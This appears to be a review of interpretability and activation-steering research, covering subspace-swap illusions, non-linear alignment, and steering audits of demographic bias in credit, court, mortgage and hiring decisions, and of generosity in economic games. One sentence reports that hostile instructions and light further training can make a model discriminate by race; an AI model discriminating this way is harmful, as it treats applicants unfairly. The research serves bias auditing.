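The study gives good evidence that about a quarter of the dimensions at Gemma's last token in layer 10 are enough to reproduce most of the name's effect on admissions. This is useful because it narrows the search to one token and a few layers. The result is much weaker evidence that Gemma has a distinct representation of race. That claim would be better supported if accuracy stayed high with a handful of dimensions and with unfamiliar names.

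### Swaps that act through dormant pathways

Makelov, Lange and Nanda found in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) that swapping activations in a learned subspace can change the output exactly as predicted even if the model does not normally use that subspace.

The simplest example from Makelov and colleagues is a network that takes a number x, computes three hidden values (x, 0, x), and outputs 0 times the first, plus 2 times the second, plus 1 times the third. The output is always x, and only the third value carries x to it. The first value varies with the input but has no effect on the output because it is multiplied by 0. The second could change the output, but it is always 0, so they call it dormant.

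The next swap is along the direction halfway between the first two values, (0.71, 0.71, 0), with a base input of 1 and a source input of 5. The hidden values are (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5). Their projections are 0.71 and 3.54, a difference of 2.83, so the swap adds 2.83 × (0.71, 0.71, 0) = (2, 2, 0) to the base. The result is (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The network behaves as if its input had been 5, although the third value, which normally carries the input to the output, is still 1. The output changed because the difference between the two first values made the swap raise the second value from 0 to 2.

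In a lending model, the first value could be information about the applicant's race that no later layer uses, and the second could be a value that affects approvals but doesn't vary with race. A learned direction that combines them would make the model appear to discriminate by race.

Makelov and colleagues found this in GPT-2 Small. The model had to complete sentences that introduce two people and then repeat one of the names. For example, the next word after "Mary and John went to the shop, and John handed a bottle of milk to" should be "Mary". They used DAS to find directions for which name comes first, and measured how much a swap reduced the model's preference for the right name. A reduction of 100% means the preference disappears on average, and a larger one means it reverses.

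| Swap | Direction inside the layer's feed-forward network | Direction in the residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The learned direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Only the part that later computation reads | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

The feed-forward network inside each layer expands the activation to 3,072 values and then compresses it to 768, so at least three quarters of the expanded activation's dimensions have no effect on the network's output. Most of the learned direction's effect depended on its component in those dimensions. Swapping all of the network's hidden values slightly strengthened the right answer, which suggests that the network plays little part in this task. Makelov and colleagues also found effective directions after replacing the network's weights with random numbers. A 100-dimensional subspace had the same problem.

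The three swaps had similar effects in the residual stream. Every update at a token passes through this stream, and Makelov and colleagues found no part of it that all later components ignored. They therefore recommend searching there and checking a direction by means other than its effect on the output. Nguyen and Tan searched the residual stream, which makes a dormant pathway less likely in their case, but they did not run the other checks.

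Several of the researchers who developed DAS disagreed. In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) argue that such directions reflect how a network really represents information and shouldn't be called illusions. They also argue that the test can reject a correct direction. In the three-value network, the third value's direction is clearly correct, but when they removed the part of it that doesn't affect the output and swapped along the rest, the output was 1.8 instead of 5.

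This counterexample is unconvincing. A swap along a direction requires a vector of length 1, but the remaining part, (0, 0.4, 0.2), has a length of 0.45, and Wu and colleagues did not scale it back to 1. With the scaling, the output is 5 and the correct direction passes the test. The misleading direction also passes, because in a network with a single output, the part that affects the output always points the same way. The toy network is too small for this test, and the GPT-2 results are better evidence.

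Wu and colleagues' stronger objection to those results is that the swap inside the feed-forward network changed GPT-2's answer in only 4.2% of cases, which they would call a failure to find anything. Their own search in the residual stream reached an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of about 70%. Makelov and colleagues had argued that a partial shift still matters, because several components often contribute to one answer, and three shifts of that size would change it. They also reported swaps that changed the answer in a second task, which was recalling facts such as the location of the Eiffel Tower. Wu and colleagues object that each direction used in those swaps was found from a single pair of facts and not tested separately, so it may only produce one particular answer.

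How much this dispute matters depends on the purpose of the edit. A company that only wants equal approval rates can use an edit that works through a dormant pathway, as long as it works reliably. But a researcher can't use such an edit to find out whether race currently drives the model's decisions, because the swap may have created the connection it appears to reveal.

### Alignments flexible enough to fit anything

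DAS looks for a rotation, but the definition of an alignment between a network and an algorithm allows much more complicated maps. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proved that any algorithm can match any network perfectly if there are no limits on the map. The proof assumes that the set of possible inputs is countable, different inputs always produce different activations, every layer can produce every output, and the network solves the task and is large enough to match the algorithm's sequence of steps.

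This result is possible because the map itself can perform the computation. If every input produces a unique activation, a sufficiently complicated map can identify the input from that activation, compute whatever the algorithm requires, and choose an activation that produces the right output.

Sutter and colleagues also trained such maps. On the task with Mary and John, their non-linear maps reached an IIA of 100% in language models with random weights, which cannot do the task. With a similar map, researchers could presumably find a "race variable" in a model that had learned nothing about names.

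The theorem doesn't cover linear maps such as rotations, and in the same experiments these maps came close to a perfect score only when the model was fully trained. This is the main argument for limiting DAS to linear maps. Researchers disagree about whether models represent concepts linearly. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) notes that small recurrent networks can represent information non-linearly, but that nobody had yet found a pretrained large language model that represents a causal variable this way. Sutter and colleagues advise using linear maps only where there is reason to think the concept is represented linearly. They also found that linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy on the task, so even linear maps may learn part of the task themselves.

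Another safeguard is to test on new material. When Sutter and colleagues used different names for training and testing, the non-linear maps failed. Running this check on a race subspace only requires setting aside some of the names.

*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, November 2026), a follow-up, weakens the case for relying on linearity alone. It describes a hypothetical English model with one extra neuron that registers whether the subject of a sentence is a man or a woman. The neuron has no outgoing connections, so it doesn't affect the model's behavior. A linear map can still combine it with the direction that controls whether a verb is singular or plural. Swaps then make it look as if the model writes "the man is" but "the woman are". Unlike the dormant value in the earlier example, the verb direction is one the model normally uses. The team found such false features in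 real language models, in tasks on grammatical agreement and two-digit addition, using linear maps only slightly more flexible than rotations. They conclude that a high IIA is necessary but not sufficient.

Nguyen and Tan's study is partly protected against this because its training answers came from what Gemma actually did when the name changed. The subspace therefore reproduces a real effect, but it is still unclear whether Gemma itself produces the effect through that subspace.

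One way to test this would be to compute the average activation for each racial group and edit only the dimensions in which those averages differ, of which there are at most three. This edit would not change a value whose average is the same for every group. In the three-value network, the difference between the activations for inputs of 5 and 1 is (4, 0, 4), so the edit would leave the dormant value unchanged. If this much smaller edit reduced Gemma's bias as much as averaging all 500 dimensions did, a dormant pathway could not explain the result.

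## Steering race, gender and competence in lending, court and hiring decisions

In three studies from 2026, researchers steered language models that were judging loan applicants, criminal defendants and job candidates. In the two that steered race or gender, steering often changed decisions that had barely changed when the researchers varied the same trait in the prompt. Some models would therefore pass an audit based on prompts but fail one based on steering.

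### Four kinds of decision

Cyberey and colleagues' audit covers four tasks:

- **Credit:** the model reads the profiles of 1,000 German bank customers and rates each one a good or bad credit risk.
- **Court:** the model convicts or acquits a defendant, and in a separate question chooses between life imprisonment and death. The only evidence is something the defendant said, written in African American Language or White Mainstream English.
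- **Admissions:** the model decides on university applications like those in Nguyen and Tan's study.
- **Medicine:** the model answers multiple-choice exam questions about a patient.

The researchers tested three general-purpose models, Llama-3.1-8B, Ministral-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, along with models trained on legal, financial or medical text for tasks in those fields. Before steering, they removed any stated race or gender from the prompt or set it to a neutral value. They then reset the activation at every token of one layer to a neutral point and added λ times the race or gender vector. They measured the effect as the slope S, the average change in the outcome per unit of λ.

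The audit keeps λ within a range that ordinary text can produce. One unit of λ corresponds to one unit of the model's disparity score, so clearly male (−1) and clearly female (1) are two units apart. Cyberey and colleagues compare S directly with the gap between female and male prompts, so their comparison includes only half of the change between λ = −1 and λ = 1.

### Credit ratings and the cue that the form missed

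The table shows the credit results in percentage points. A negative number means the model is less likely to rate women as bad risks.

| Model | Gender stated in the form | Steering (S) | Steering with a second gender vector (S) | Most strongly gendered names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.69 | −5.11 | −4.82 | −4.26 |
| Ministral-8B | −1.16 | −2.36 | −0.93 | −2.94 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −1.30 | −1.17 | −1.78 | −0.91 |
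| Fin-Llama3 (finance) | +1.10 | −3.66 | −2.15 | −1.84 |

Steering towards "female" improved the ratings in all four models, so an auditor who had predicted a penalty for women would have been wrong every time. (Another table in the paper swaps Qwen's −1.30 and −1.78.)

The effects of changing the prompt and steering differed most clearly in Llama. Changing "male" to "female" in the form lowered the probability of a bad rating by 0.69 percentage points. Steering lowered it by 5.11 percentage points per unit of λ, or about 10 points between λ = −1 and λ = 1. A sceptic could say that steering created a bias the model doesn't normally have.

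Cyberey and colleagues responded with another prompt test. They removed the stated gender from the same 1,000 profiles and added first names, using US records of how many girls and boys received each name. With names that belong almost exclusively to one gender, Llama's gap was −4.26 points. Fin-Llama3 had favoured men when the form stated gender, but with names it favoured women, as steering had suggested. This test involved no edits to the models' activations, so a strong gender signal can affect these ratings in ordinary use, an effect that the earlier test using the form's gender field had not detected.

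This is the audit's best evidence, but the names probably contribute something besides gender. When the test also included names that were about 90% male or female, Llama's gap shrank to −1.26. Those names still clearly indicate gender, so we would expect a much smaller drop if gender alone caused the gap. Names given almost exclusively to one gender may differ in other ways, such as being rarer, since parents have given most very common girls' names to at least a few boys.

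The results for Llama don't have to conflict. If gender affects the rating only through the steered direction, and the effect is linear, the gap caused by any cue should equal S times the distance that the cue moves the activation, in units of λ. The form's gender field would then have to move the activation by 0.69 / 5.11 ≈ 0.14 units, and the strongly gendered names by 4.26 / 5.11 ≈ 0.83 units. Both are well within the range of two units, so the field may just be a weak cue.

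This explanation fails for Fin-Llama3, because moving towards "female" at a slope of −3.66 can't produce a gap of +1.10. The gender field must also affect that model in some other way. An auditor could test the explanation for Llama by measuring how far each cue moves the activation while the model reads the credit form. Cyberey and colleagues measured this for names, but in a separate prompt that asked the model to complete "The gender of [name] is".

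### Court decisions, where stating race reverses the result

In the court task, Cyberey and colleagues used 500 pairs of sentences and asked the model about each one five times. The table shows the effect on conviction rates, in percentage points. A positive number means more convictions for Black defendants, for speakers of African American Language, or after steering towards "Black".

| Model | Defendant's dialect | Race stated | Steering with the dialect vector (S) | Steering with a second race vector (S) |
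|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | −1.41 | −14.44 | 3.21 | 2.69 |
| Ministral-8B | −0.29 | −7.78 | 6.61 | 6.39 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −1.88 | −6.35 | 2.25 | 1.75 |
| Saul-7B (law) | 2.91 | −14.70 | 19.66 | 4.62 |

Every model convicted defendants less often when the prompt called them Black than when it called them White. Steering towards "Black" instead raised convictions in every model, for speakers of both dialects.

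One possible explanation is that developers have trained models to be careful when a prompt mentions race, and they overcorrect. Steering adds the race signal without mentioning race, so it may not trigger that caution. The vector may instead represent a way of speaking, rather than race itself, that the models associate with guilt. The second race vector doesn't rule this out, because the texts in which people wrote as members of another race may also differ in dialect.

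Cyberey and colleagues suggest that part of the disagreement comes from a mismatch between the sentences' labels and the models' associations. To test this without steering, an auditor could sort the sentences by their projection onto the race vector instead of by label, and check whether the model convicts more often when the projection is higher. If it does, the race signal affects convictions in ordinary use. So far, prompt tests support the steering result in only one of the four models, Saul, which convicted speakers of African American Language more often.

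Saul's slope also depended heavily on the choice of vector. It was 19.66 with the dialect vector and 4.62 with the other, so an auditor who allowed up to 5 points per unit would fail the model using the first vector and pass it using the second. Cyberey and colleagues say the likely reason is that the two vectors come from different layers and have different scales. They describe steering as the more consistent method because the vectors agreed on the sign for convictions in every model, whereas the two prompt tests disagreed for Saul and differed greatly in size for the other models. The agreement on sign is useful evidence, but Saul's slope is too uncertain for a regulator to use as a measure of how biased the model is.

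### Whether the edit disturbed anything else

Steering had much less effect in the other two tasks. With the same vector, Llama's slope for gender was −0.21 points in admissions, compared with −5.11 in credit. No slope in admissions was larger than 1.44 points in either direction, and most models also showed little bias on the medical questions. Steering therefore doesn't change every decision it is applied to, which is evidence against the idea that it merely disrupts the model.

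Cyberey and colleagues also checked whether steering changed how much the models relied on the rest of the credit form. They used the first-order Sobol' index, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much of the variation in the output comes from one input:

index = variance of the average output across the input's values / total variance of the output

The index for credit history would be 0 if the average rating were the same for every type of credit history, and 1 if credit history alone determined the rating. In Llama it was 0.33 without any gender information and 0.34 under steering. For the five most important inputs in each model, steering changed the index by at most 0.01, stating gender changed it by at most 0.02, and adding names changed it by up to 0.07. The larger change from names is another sign that they convey more than gender.

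In admissions, steering was less precise. It lowered Ministral's index for grades from 0.63 to between 0.58 and 0.59, while names lowered it to 0.60.

This check has limits even for credit. The index doesn't change if steering raises or lowers every applicant's probability by the same amount, and it covers only information on the form. If the gender vector also represents assertiveness, for example, steering could change the ratings through assertiveness without changing any index.

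### The mortgage study

In the credit task, tests with ordinary names eventually confirmed the steering result. Tripathy and Buckmann found no such confirmation in their mortgage study of Gemma-3-12B-IT. Approval rates were 27.27% for White names and 27.13% for Black names. The 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from about half a percentage point in favour of Black names to about three quarters of a percentage point in favour of White names, so any average racial preference must be small for these names and this prompt.

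They then steered 100 of the pairs at every second layer, with λ between 5 and 40. At λ = 40, steering in layers 18 to 24 flipped nearly all of the 32 White-name approvals. Steering in early or late layers had little effect.

The lack of effect in late layers is surprising because the race difference is largest there. To test whether the late signal was noise, Tripathy and Buckmann added the vectors from layers 40, 42, 44 and 46 at layer 24. These vectors turned approvals into denials at lower values of λ than layer 24's own vector did. With the vector from layer 46, all 32 approvals became denials at λ = 10. Tripathy and Buckmann conclude that the model amplifies information about race but learns not to use it in later layers, and that the last layer suppresses it as a fail-safe.

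A simpler explanation is that the answer may be largely fixed before the late layers, so adding a vector there would have little effect whether or not the model had learned to ignore race. The sharp drop in the difference at the last layer is also weak evidence of a fail-safe. Models of this kind rescale the whole activation just before computing the answer, and if the measurements include that step, every difference shrinks. Suppressing the race signal alone should also have made the paired activations more similar at the last layer, but their similarity dips slightly there.

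Tripathy and Buckmann also report that hostile instructions and a small amount of further training can make the model discriminate by race.

### What 32 approvals can show

The sample is small, but chance can't explain the flips. If the true flip rate were 80%, all 32 approvals would flip less than 0.1% of the time. It is harder to tell whether they flipped because of race or because very strong steering makes Gemma deny applications.

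The asymmetry that Tripathy and Buckmann emphasise is between White-name approvals and Black-name denials, so the two tests differ in the original decision as well as in the direction of the push. Their design has four conditions, which allow a cleaner comparison:

| Original decision and push | If the "Black" signal lowers approval | If any large push causes denial | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
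| White name approved, pushed towards "Black" | Flips | Flips | Nearly all flip |
| Black name approved, pushed towards "White" | Stays approved | Flips | No flip rate in the text |
| White name denied, pushed towards "Black" | Stays denied | Stays denied | Few flip |
| Black name denied, pushed towards "White" | May flip | Stays denied | Few flip |

The 31 Black-name approvals steered towards "White" are the deciding case. An appendix figure plots every combination, but the accompanying text describes the Black-name denials twice, apparently by mistake, and never gives a result for the approvals. If those approvals remained approvals, race would be the better explanation. If they became denials too, the main result would be little evidence of an effect of race. The three results reported in the text fit a general shift towards denial at least as well as they fit an effect of race, because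 steering in either direction turned hardly any denials into approvals.

The flip rate itself may also create part of the asymmetry, because it depends on how close each application was to the threshold. Suppose two approved applications have score gaps M of 0.5 and 5, and steering lowers both by 1. The first applicant's probability of approval falls from 62% to 38%, which flips the decision, while the second's falls only from 99.3% to 98.2%. The flip rate is 50% and the average probability falls by about 13 points, even though M changed by the same amount in both cases.

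A slope based on probabilities, like the one in the credit audit, has a milder version of this problem, since probabilities near 0% or 100% barely change. The average change in M would be the fairest way to compare the four conditions. Gemma denied 73% of the applications, and many of those applicants probably had such weak finances that a change in M large enough to reverse an approval would not have reversed their denial.

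### The length of the push

The race difference is about 1% of the size of an activation, so steering with λ = 40 adds a vector about 40% of that size. A vector that large could disrupt the model regardless of what it represents.

Tripathy and Buckmann ran a placebo test to address this concern. They computed vectors from pairs of White names and from pairs of Black names, and these flipped far fewer approvals. However, the within-race vectors were also much shorter, and the study doesn't report scaling them to the same length as the main vector, so they pushed the model less at any given λ. Random differences between names largely cancel out in an average, so the short length of these vectors is evidence that the main vector reflects a consistent difference between Black and White names. It doesn't show that this difference, rather than the size of the push, caused the denials.

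The vectors from late layers, by contrast, are longer than layer 24's own, because the race difference only begins to grow around layer 24 and peaks near the end. Their length alone could explain why they worked at lower values of λ.

*The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) compared a vector associated with a particular action with a random vector of the same length. Each led the model to choose the intended action in 3.6% of cases, so the targeted vector had no advantage. In the mortgage study, a random vector with the same length as the race vector would show how many of the 32 denials come from the size of the added vector rather than its direction.

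The answer format is also a concern because "A" always meant approve and "B" always meant deny, so steering that favoured the letter "B" would look like racial bias. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) kept the steering vector fixed and changed only how the answers were labelled. In some models and tasks, the effect followed the answer's original position rather than its meaning. A letter preference is less likely here because the race vector doesn't come from examples with opposite answers. But the version of Gemma without instruction training approved every mortgage, and Tripathy and Buckmann suspect that this was because "A" is the more common token. Swapping the letters would be an easy check.

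### Qwen and Llama

Replications in Qwen2.5-14B and Llama-3.1-8B support the finding that models can represent race internally while treating the names alike. Neither model showed a racial gap in its decisions, and in both the internal difference grew across the layers.

The steering results were less consistent. Qwen's sensitive layers came later than Gemma's, and its asymmetry ran in the opposite direction. If that means approvals for applicants with Black names turned into denials when steering made the applicants seem White, a stereotype against Black borrowers can't be the cause. The reversal would be easier to explain if strong steering disrupts each model differently.

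At the layers where steering affected Llama-3.1-8B, the combined probability of the two valid answers, "A" and "B", fell below 50%. Tripathy and Buckmann suggest that the model's smaller size is the reason. But in the credit audit, steering the same model with a vector scaled to ordinary text changed its ratings steadily. The tasks and traits differ, so the comparison is loose, but steering strength is at least as plausible an explanation as model size.

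### Competence, which should affect hiring

Employers want hiring decisions to depend on competence, so it would be worrying if steering a model's representation of competence had no effect. In *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, Fuentes and Mueller (2026) computed an expertise vector from sentences that mention no profession and have nothing to do with hiring, such as "I've studied this topic in depth for years" and "I'm just starting to learn about this topic." They added the vector at the last token while three models assessed 111 résumés for an IT job. Each résumé appeared with four names, which signalled a Black or White man or woman.

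| Model | Hired when steered towards "novice" | Hired without steering | Hired when steered towards "expert" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 24.8% | 49.6% | 74.6% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 52.7% | 78.4% | 78.4% |
| Llama-3-8B | 41.2% | 95.3% | 98.9% |

Steering changed Gemma-2-2B's hiring decisions in both predicted directions, which is better evidence than the mortgage study offers. Steering towards "expert" raised hiring by 25 points, which would not have happened if any large intervention simply made the model reject people. Gemma-2-9B responded only to steering meant to lower hiring. Llama already hired almost everyone, so steering had little room to raise its hiring rate.

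It is less clear that the expertise vector represents expertise specifically, because it may partly represent how good a candidate is overall. Fuentes and Mueller built similar vectors for other qualities that employers value, and most of them pointed in similar directions. When they steered Llama towards collaboration or adaptability, it hired every applicant. Steering away from these qualities lowered the hiring rate to 85.4% and 88.5%, compared with 41.2% for expertise, but the vectors may differ in length, so these effects may not be directly comparable.

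They also built a vector specifically for hiring, from résumés that did or did not suit the job. It lowered Llama's hiring rate to 2.7%. This is weaker evidence despite the larger effect, because they chose the vector's layer and token position by how much steering there favoured "Yes" over "No" on 20 of the IT prompts. The selection therefore favoured a large effect on hiring.

Llama's results also show that a signal can change a model's decisions without explaining the ones it normally makes. Adding the expertise vector raised Llama's hiring rate, and subtracting it lowered the rate. Without steering, however, the applicants Llama rejected had slightly higher expertise scores than those it hired (0.17 compared with 0.16). In both Gemma models, the hired applicants scored higher, as expected if expertise helped. Fuentes and Mueller conclude that Llama relies more on other qualities, such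 as adaptability and teamwork.

The paper then tests whether race and gender affect the expertise signal. This would be a subtler kind of bias, in which a name changes how competent an applicant seems to the model, and therefore the decision. When people asked the models work-related questions and mentioned their race, gender or income, the expertise score varied between groups, often with little change in the complexity of the answers. The paper is inconsistent about hiring. The main text states that the signals behind hiring differ between demographic groups, but an appendix reports no significant differences.

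Gemma-2-2B hired between 46.85% and 50.45% of each group, but with 111 résumés per group, the confidence intervals extend about 9 points in each direction, so a moderate bias could go unnoticed. Comparing the decisions on the same résumé under different names would give a more sensitive test with the same data.

### "Can change" and "does change"

The mortgage and credit studies both conclude that tests of a model's outputs can miss bias inside it. However, an internal signal that could change decisions if it were stronger may normally have no effect on them. The results of 1,500 name changes suggest this is true of Gemma's mortgage decisions.

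*When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) notes that a steering vector may produce the expected answer without recreating an activation that the model would compute by itself. A changed answer is therefore not enough to show how the model normally reaches its decisions. This objection applies especially to the mortgage experiment, because the smallest push that Tripathy and Buckmann tested was five times the average effect of a real name, which is defined as λ = 1.

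The strongest argument for using steering in an audit is that a prompt test covers only the cues that someone thought to include. Llama's decisions showed almost no gender effect until Cyberey and colleagues replaced the form's gender field with strongly gendered names. Similarly, large racial gaps appeared when Karvonen and Marks added a company description to a simple hiring prompt. No auditor can try every name, hobby, phrase and instruction that a model might encounter. Steering can reveal a sensitivity without a list of cues, and auditors can use the result to decide what to test further.

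But that reply is only a reason to look for a missing cue, and doesn't show that one exists. In the credit task, such a cue was found. In the court task, dialect produced at most a small gap and stating race reversed the result, so it is still unclear whether anything a defendant might say would produce the bias that steering suggests. For mortgages, the evidence so far supports a narrower claim than "biased internals". Gemma represents the difference between Black and White names, but ordinary names barely affect its decisions. A steering push many times larger than that difference can turn approvals into denials, though the experiment doesn't show why.

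Tripathy and Buckmann suggest that regulators could require companies to show that adding demographic vectors at the most sensitive layers does not systematically alter outcomes. Without a limit on the steering strength λ, almost any model would fail. A sensible limit would be the largest shift along the demographic direction that auditors can produce with realistic applications, including ones with unusual names and indirect cues. Llama's credit ratings would probably fail that test, because names alone moved them by more than 4 points. Gemma's mortgage decisions might well pass, but nobody has measured how far realistic applications can shift them.

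## Steering fairness and generosity as values

Steering can target a model's preference about how to share goods, such as a leaning towards even splits or giving, as well as its representation of traits like race, gender and competence in the person it is judging. A researcher can check a gender signal against a list of first names, but has no similar list for generosity. The main evidence that a model is generous is what it gives away, and several motives can lead to the same gift.

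The most detailed experiment is Zhang and colleagues' dictator-game study of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which appeared in April 2026 and was revised in October. They looked for the internal features that influence how much the model gives, changed them, and tried the same change in other games.

### From one word to 2,048 features

Zhang and colleagues told Llama to divide $100 with another player and answer with a single whole number, the amount the other player would get. Two versions of the prompt were identical except that one called the model a "generous" decision maker and the other a "selfish" one. The researchers ran each prompt once, took the ten most likely next tokens and averaged the valid amounts among them, weighted by probability. The resulting gifts, mentioned earlier, were 49.1% for "generous", 22.1% for "selfish" and 46.4% with neither word.

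They then compared the activations at the last token of the two prompts and used sparse autoencoders to break the difference down into features. The autoencoders contain more than 8 million features across the model's 32 layers. To discard features that depended on the exact wording, the team wrote eight more pairs of prompts, which used sums of $20, $70 or $128 or made changes such as replacing "selfish" with "egoistic". Of the features that were active in every pair and pointed the same way each time, they kept the 2,048 most closely aligned with the generous–selfish difference. Most of these are in the middle layers, with a peak around layer 20.

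Next, they sorted the features by the kind of task that activates them. They used 90 benchmark questions that call for quick judgements, such as whether a film review is positive, and 90 that call for several steps of reasoning, such as arithmetic word problems. If a feature is active on n_R of the reasoning questions and n_Q of the quick ones, its score is

D = (n_R − n_Q) / (n_R + n_Q)

The paper labels 328 features with high scores "System 2" and 327 with low scores "System 1", after the psychological distinction between slow and fast thinking. It leaves the other 1,393 unclassified.

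### Swapping the features and adding them up

In the first causal test, the team ran Llama on the generous prompt but replaced the values of some features with their values from the selfish prompt. Replacing the reasoning features lowered the average gift by 10.3 percentage points, compared with 1.0 point for the quick-judgement features and 0.6 for an equal number of random unclassified features. Using values from the generous prompt while Llama processed the selfish one raised gifts in a similar pattern. Average gifts under the two personas differ by 27 points, so the reasoning features alone reproduced a little over a third of the gap.

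The random features are a demanding control in one respect, because they come from the same 2,048 candidates and so also differ between the generous and selfish prompts. But the team matched only the number of features, not the size of the change. If the reasoning features differ more between the two prompts than the random ones do, swapping them is a larger edit, which may explain part of the difference between 10.3 and 0.6.

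For the second test, Zhang and colleagues combined the 655 classified features into a steering vector. Each feature contributes its direction dᵢ, multiplied by the difference Δfᵢ between its activation in the generous prompt and in the selfish one:

h′ = h + λ Σ Δfᵢ dᵢ

At λ = 1, the edit is as large as the change in these features when "generous" replaces "selfish". This is a far more natural scale than the λ = 40 used in the mortgage experiment. The team applied the edit to the neutral prompt with λ at −3, −1, 1 and 3. Positive values moved the gifts towards an even split, and negative values moved them towards zero.

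The same vector also changed Llama's decisions in games that were not used to build it. In the trust game, an investor with $100 sends some of it to another player, who receives triple the amount and may return a share. Llama invested 16.4% without steering, 43.2% at λ = 1 and 2.8% at λ = −1. Its contributions to a shared fund in a four-player public goods game also rose at λ = 1 and fell at λ = −1. This is the study's best evidence that Llama relies on some of the same features across several games.

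### Generosity, fairness or less selfishness

The word "generous" raised Llama's gift by only 2.7 points above its neutral level, while "selfish" lowered it by 24.3. The selfish prompt therefore accounts for nine tenths of the difference in behaviour between the two prompts behind the vector. The vector could be a selfishness signal with its sign reversed, containing little generosity. A researcher could test this by computing one vector from neutral to generous and another from selfish to neutral, then checking whether they point the same way and have the same effects.

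A player might give away half the money out of concern for the recipient, a dislike of inequality or respect for a social norm, so the gift alone doesn't reveal the motive. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) found that reasoning models also gave more in the dictator game when researchers induced sadness, through either prompting or steering. Sadness is an unlikely explanation for Llama's gifts, since features that promote emotional words such as "hate" or "happy" had little effect in Zhang and colleagues' swaps. But the sadness result shows that a vector can increase giving without representing generosity or fairness.

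The responder's role in the ultimatum game is more informative. Llama's minimum acceptable offer rose at λ = 1 and fell at λ = −1. Under the Fehr–Schmidt calculations, more generosity should have lowered it. The result fits a preference for equality, but also a loss of selfishness, since a purely selfish responder would accept any positive offer.

A preference for equality explains the trust game results less well. An investor who expects nothing back can make the two payoffs equal by sending $25, which leaves each player with $75. At λ = 1, Llama sent $43.20 on average, which would leave it with $56.80 and the other player with $129.60. An investor who wanted equal payoffs would send that much only if they expected to get some of it back.

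Dictator games that change how much the recipient gets for each dollar given could help decide between these readings. A player who wants equal payoffs gives $20 of the $100 if each dollar given becomes $4, but $80 if it becomes 25 cents. A player who hands over half gives $50 in both games. Zhang and colleagues ran both versions and state that positive steering increased the gifts, but they don't discuss whether the gifts approached $20 and $80, or $50 in both.

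### The vector may be about numbers

The experiments don't rule out that the features make particular answers more likely without representing self-interest or fairness. The team interpreted each feature by comparing the words it promotes with lists of keywords. They classed features that promote "zero" and "null" as self-interested, and features that promote "half" or "split" as being about fairness. This labeled 67.4% of the features related to strategy as self-interested and 32.6% as being about fairness. But 0 and 50 are also the most obvious answers to the question Llama was asked, so a feature that promotes "zero" could lower the gift even if it had nothing to do with selfishness. Similarly, one of the "fairness" features promotes "middle" and "central", in both Czech and English, so it may represent a midpoint rather than fairness.

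The division into quick and reasoning features has the same weakness. Most fairness features fell into the reasoning group, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that fairness may be tied to deliberation, as some theories of human altruism hold. But a feature for halves would also land in that group, because arithmetic problems often involve fractions. One sample question, for example, involves a robe that needs two bolts of blue fibre and half as much white. Such a feature might well have a large effect on a numerical answer.

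In all the games, the socially minded answer is also the larger number. Llama had to state how much to give, offer, contribute, invest or demand as a minimum, and positive steering raised all these amounts. The eight extra pairs of prompts also asked for the other player's share. They rule out features for the number 50, since half of $128 is $64, but not features for "half" or "zero". A simple test would be to ask the model how much it wants to keep, because a vector for generosity should lower that number and a vector for larger numbers should raise it.

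The team ran a placebo test with three reasoning puzzles. In one, a bat and a ball cost $12 together, the bat costs $10 more than the ball, and the model has to work out the ball's price ($1). Steering barely changed the answers, so the vector doesn't shift every number a model writes. However, each puzzle has one correct answer, and steering that is too weak to change a confident answer could still change a choice that has no single correct answer.

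Open choices that involve no other person would make a better placebo, and Zhang and colleagues steered Llama on two such tasks. It divided $100 between cash and a risky asset that either doubles or becomes worthless, and, separately, between cash today and an investment that pays 10% after a year. They chose these tasks not as placebos but because people's social preferences correlate with their attitudes to risk and waiting. They plot the results in an appendix but never state which way the choices moved. A shift towards $50 in both tasks would support the explanation based on halves, and no shift would make a social preference more likely.

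### Choices that separate the motives

Choices between fixed payoffs avoid much of this ambiguity, because the model picks an option instead of naming an amount. For example, in two invented menus, option A gives each player $50. Option B gives the model $60 in both menus, but gives the other player $100 in the first and $30 in the second.

| What the player wants | First menu: $60 and $100 | Second menu: $60 and $30 |
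|---|---|---|
| The most money for itself | B | B |
| The smallest gap | A | A |
| The largest total | B | A |
| The largest lead over the other player | A | B |

Each motive produces a different pair of choices, so two questions are enough to tell them apart. *IDEEA* tested Llama 3 8B on 240 such menus, five times each. The steering directions came from answers Llama wrote while playing someone who either dislikes or tolerates inequality. The answers were about everyday dilemmas, such as how friends should share a pizza with one oversized slice. These texts contain no payoffs to divide, so a direction computed from them is less likely to represent an amount such as "half" or "zero".

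A regression coefficient measures how strongly each motive predicts the model's choices. Steering towards equality raised its coefficient from 0.09 to 0.56, and steering towards the total payoff raised its coefficient from 0.09 to 0.53. The motives that were already stronger changed less, from 0.26 to 0.45 for the lead and from 0.56 to 0.66 for the model's own payoff. The method chooses among several directions for each concept depending on the input, but for equality a single fixed direction worked just as well, raising the coefficient to 0.57.

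These figures may somewhat overstate the effects, because the researchers chose the steering settings on the same menus they used to measure the effects. More importantly, they report only the coefficient for the motive they were steering. If the equality direction also raised the coefficient for the total, it might represent general consideration for others. Some overlap between directions is likely, because the contrast texts use an "altruistic" character as the opposite of self-interest and an "individualistic" character as the opposite of concern for the total. Those two directions may therefore be nearly opposite.

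### An altruism vector from moral dilemmas

In *Persona Vectors in Games* (March 2026), Sun and Zhang also started from text without a game in it. Qwen 2.5-7B answered 50 moral dilemmas on topics such as charity, volunteering and helping colleagues, with five instructions encouraging selfless answers and five encouraging self-interested ones. GPT-4.1-mini rated each answer for altruism from 0 to 100, and the researchers kept the pairs in which the selfless answer scored at least 50 and the self-interested answer scored below 50. The vector is the average difference between the activations for the two sets of answers at layer 20 of 28.

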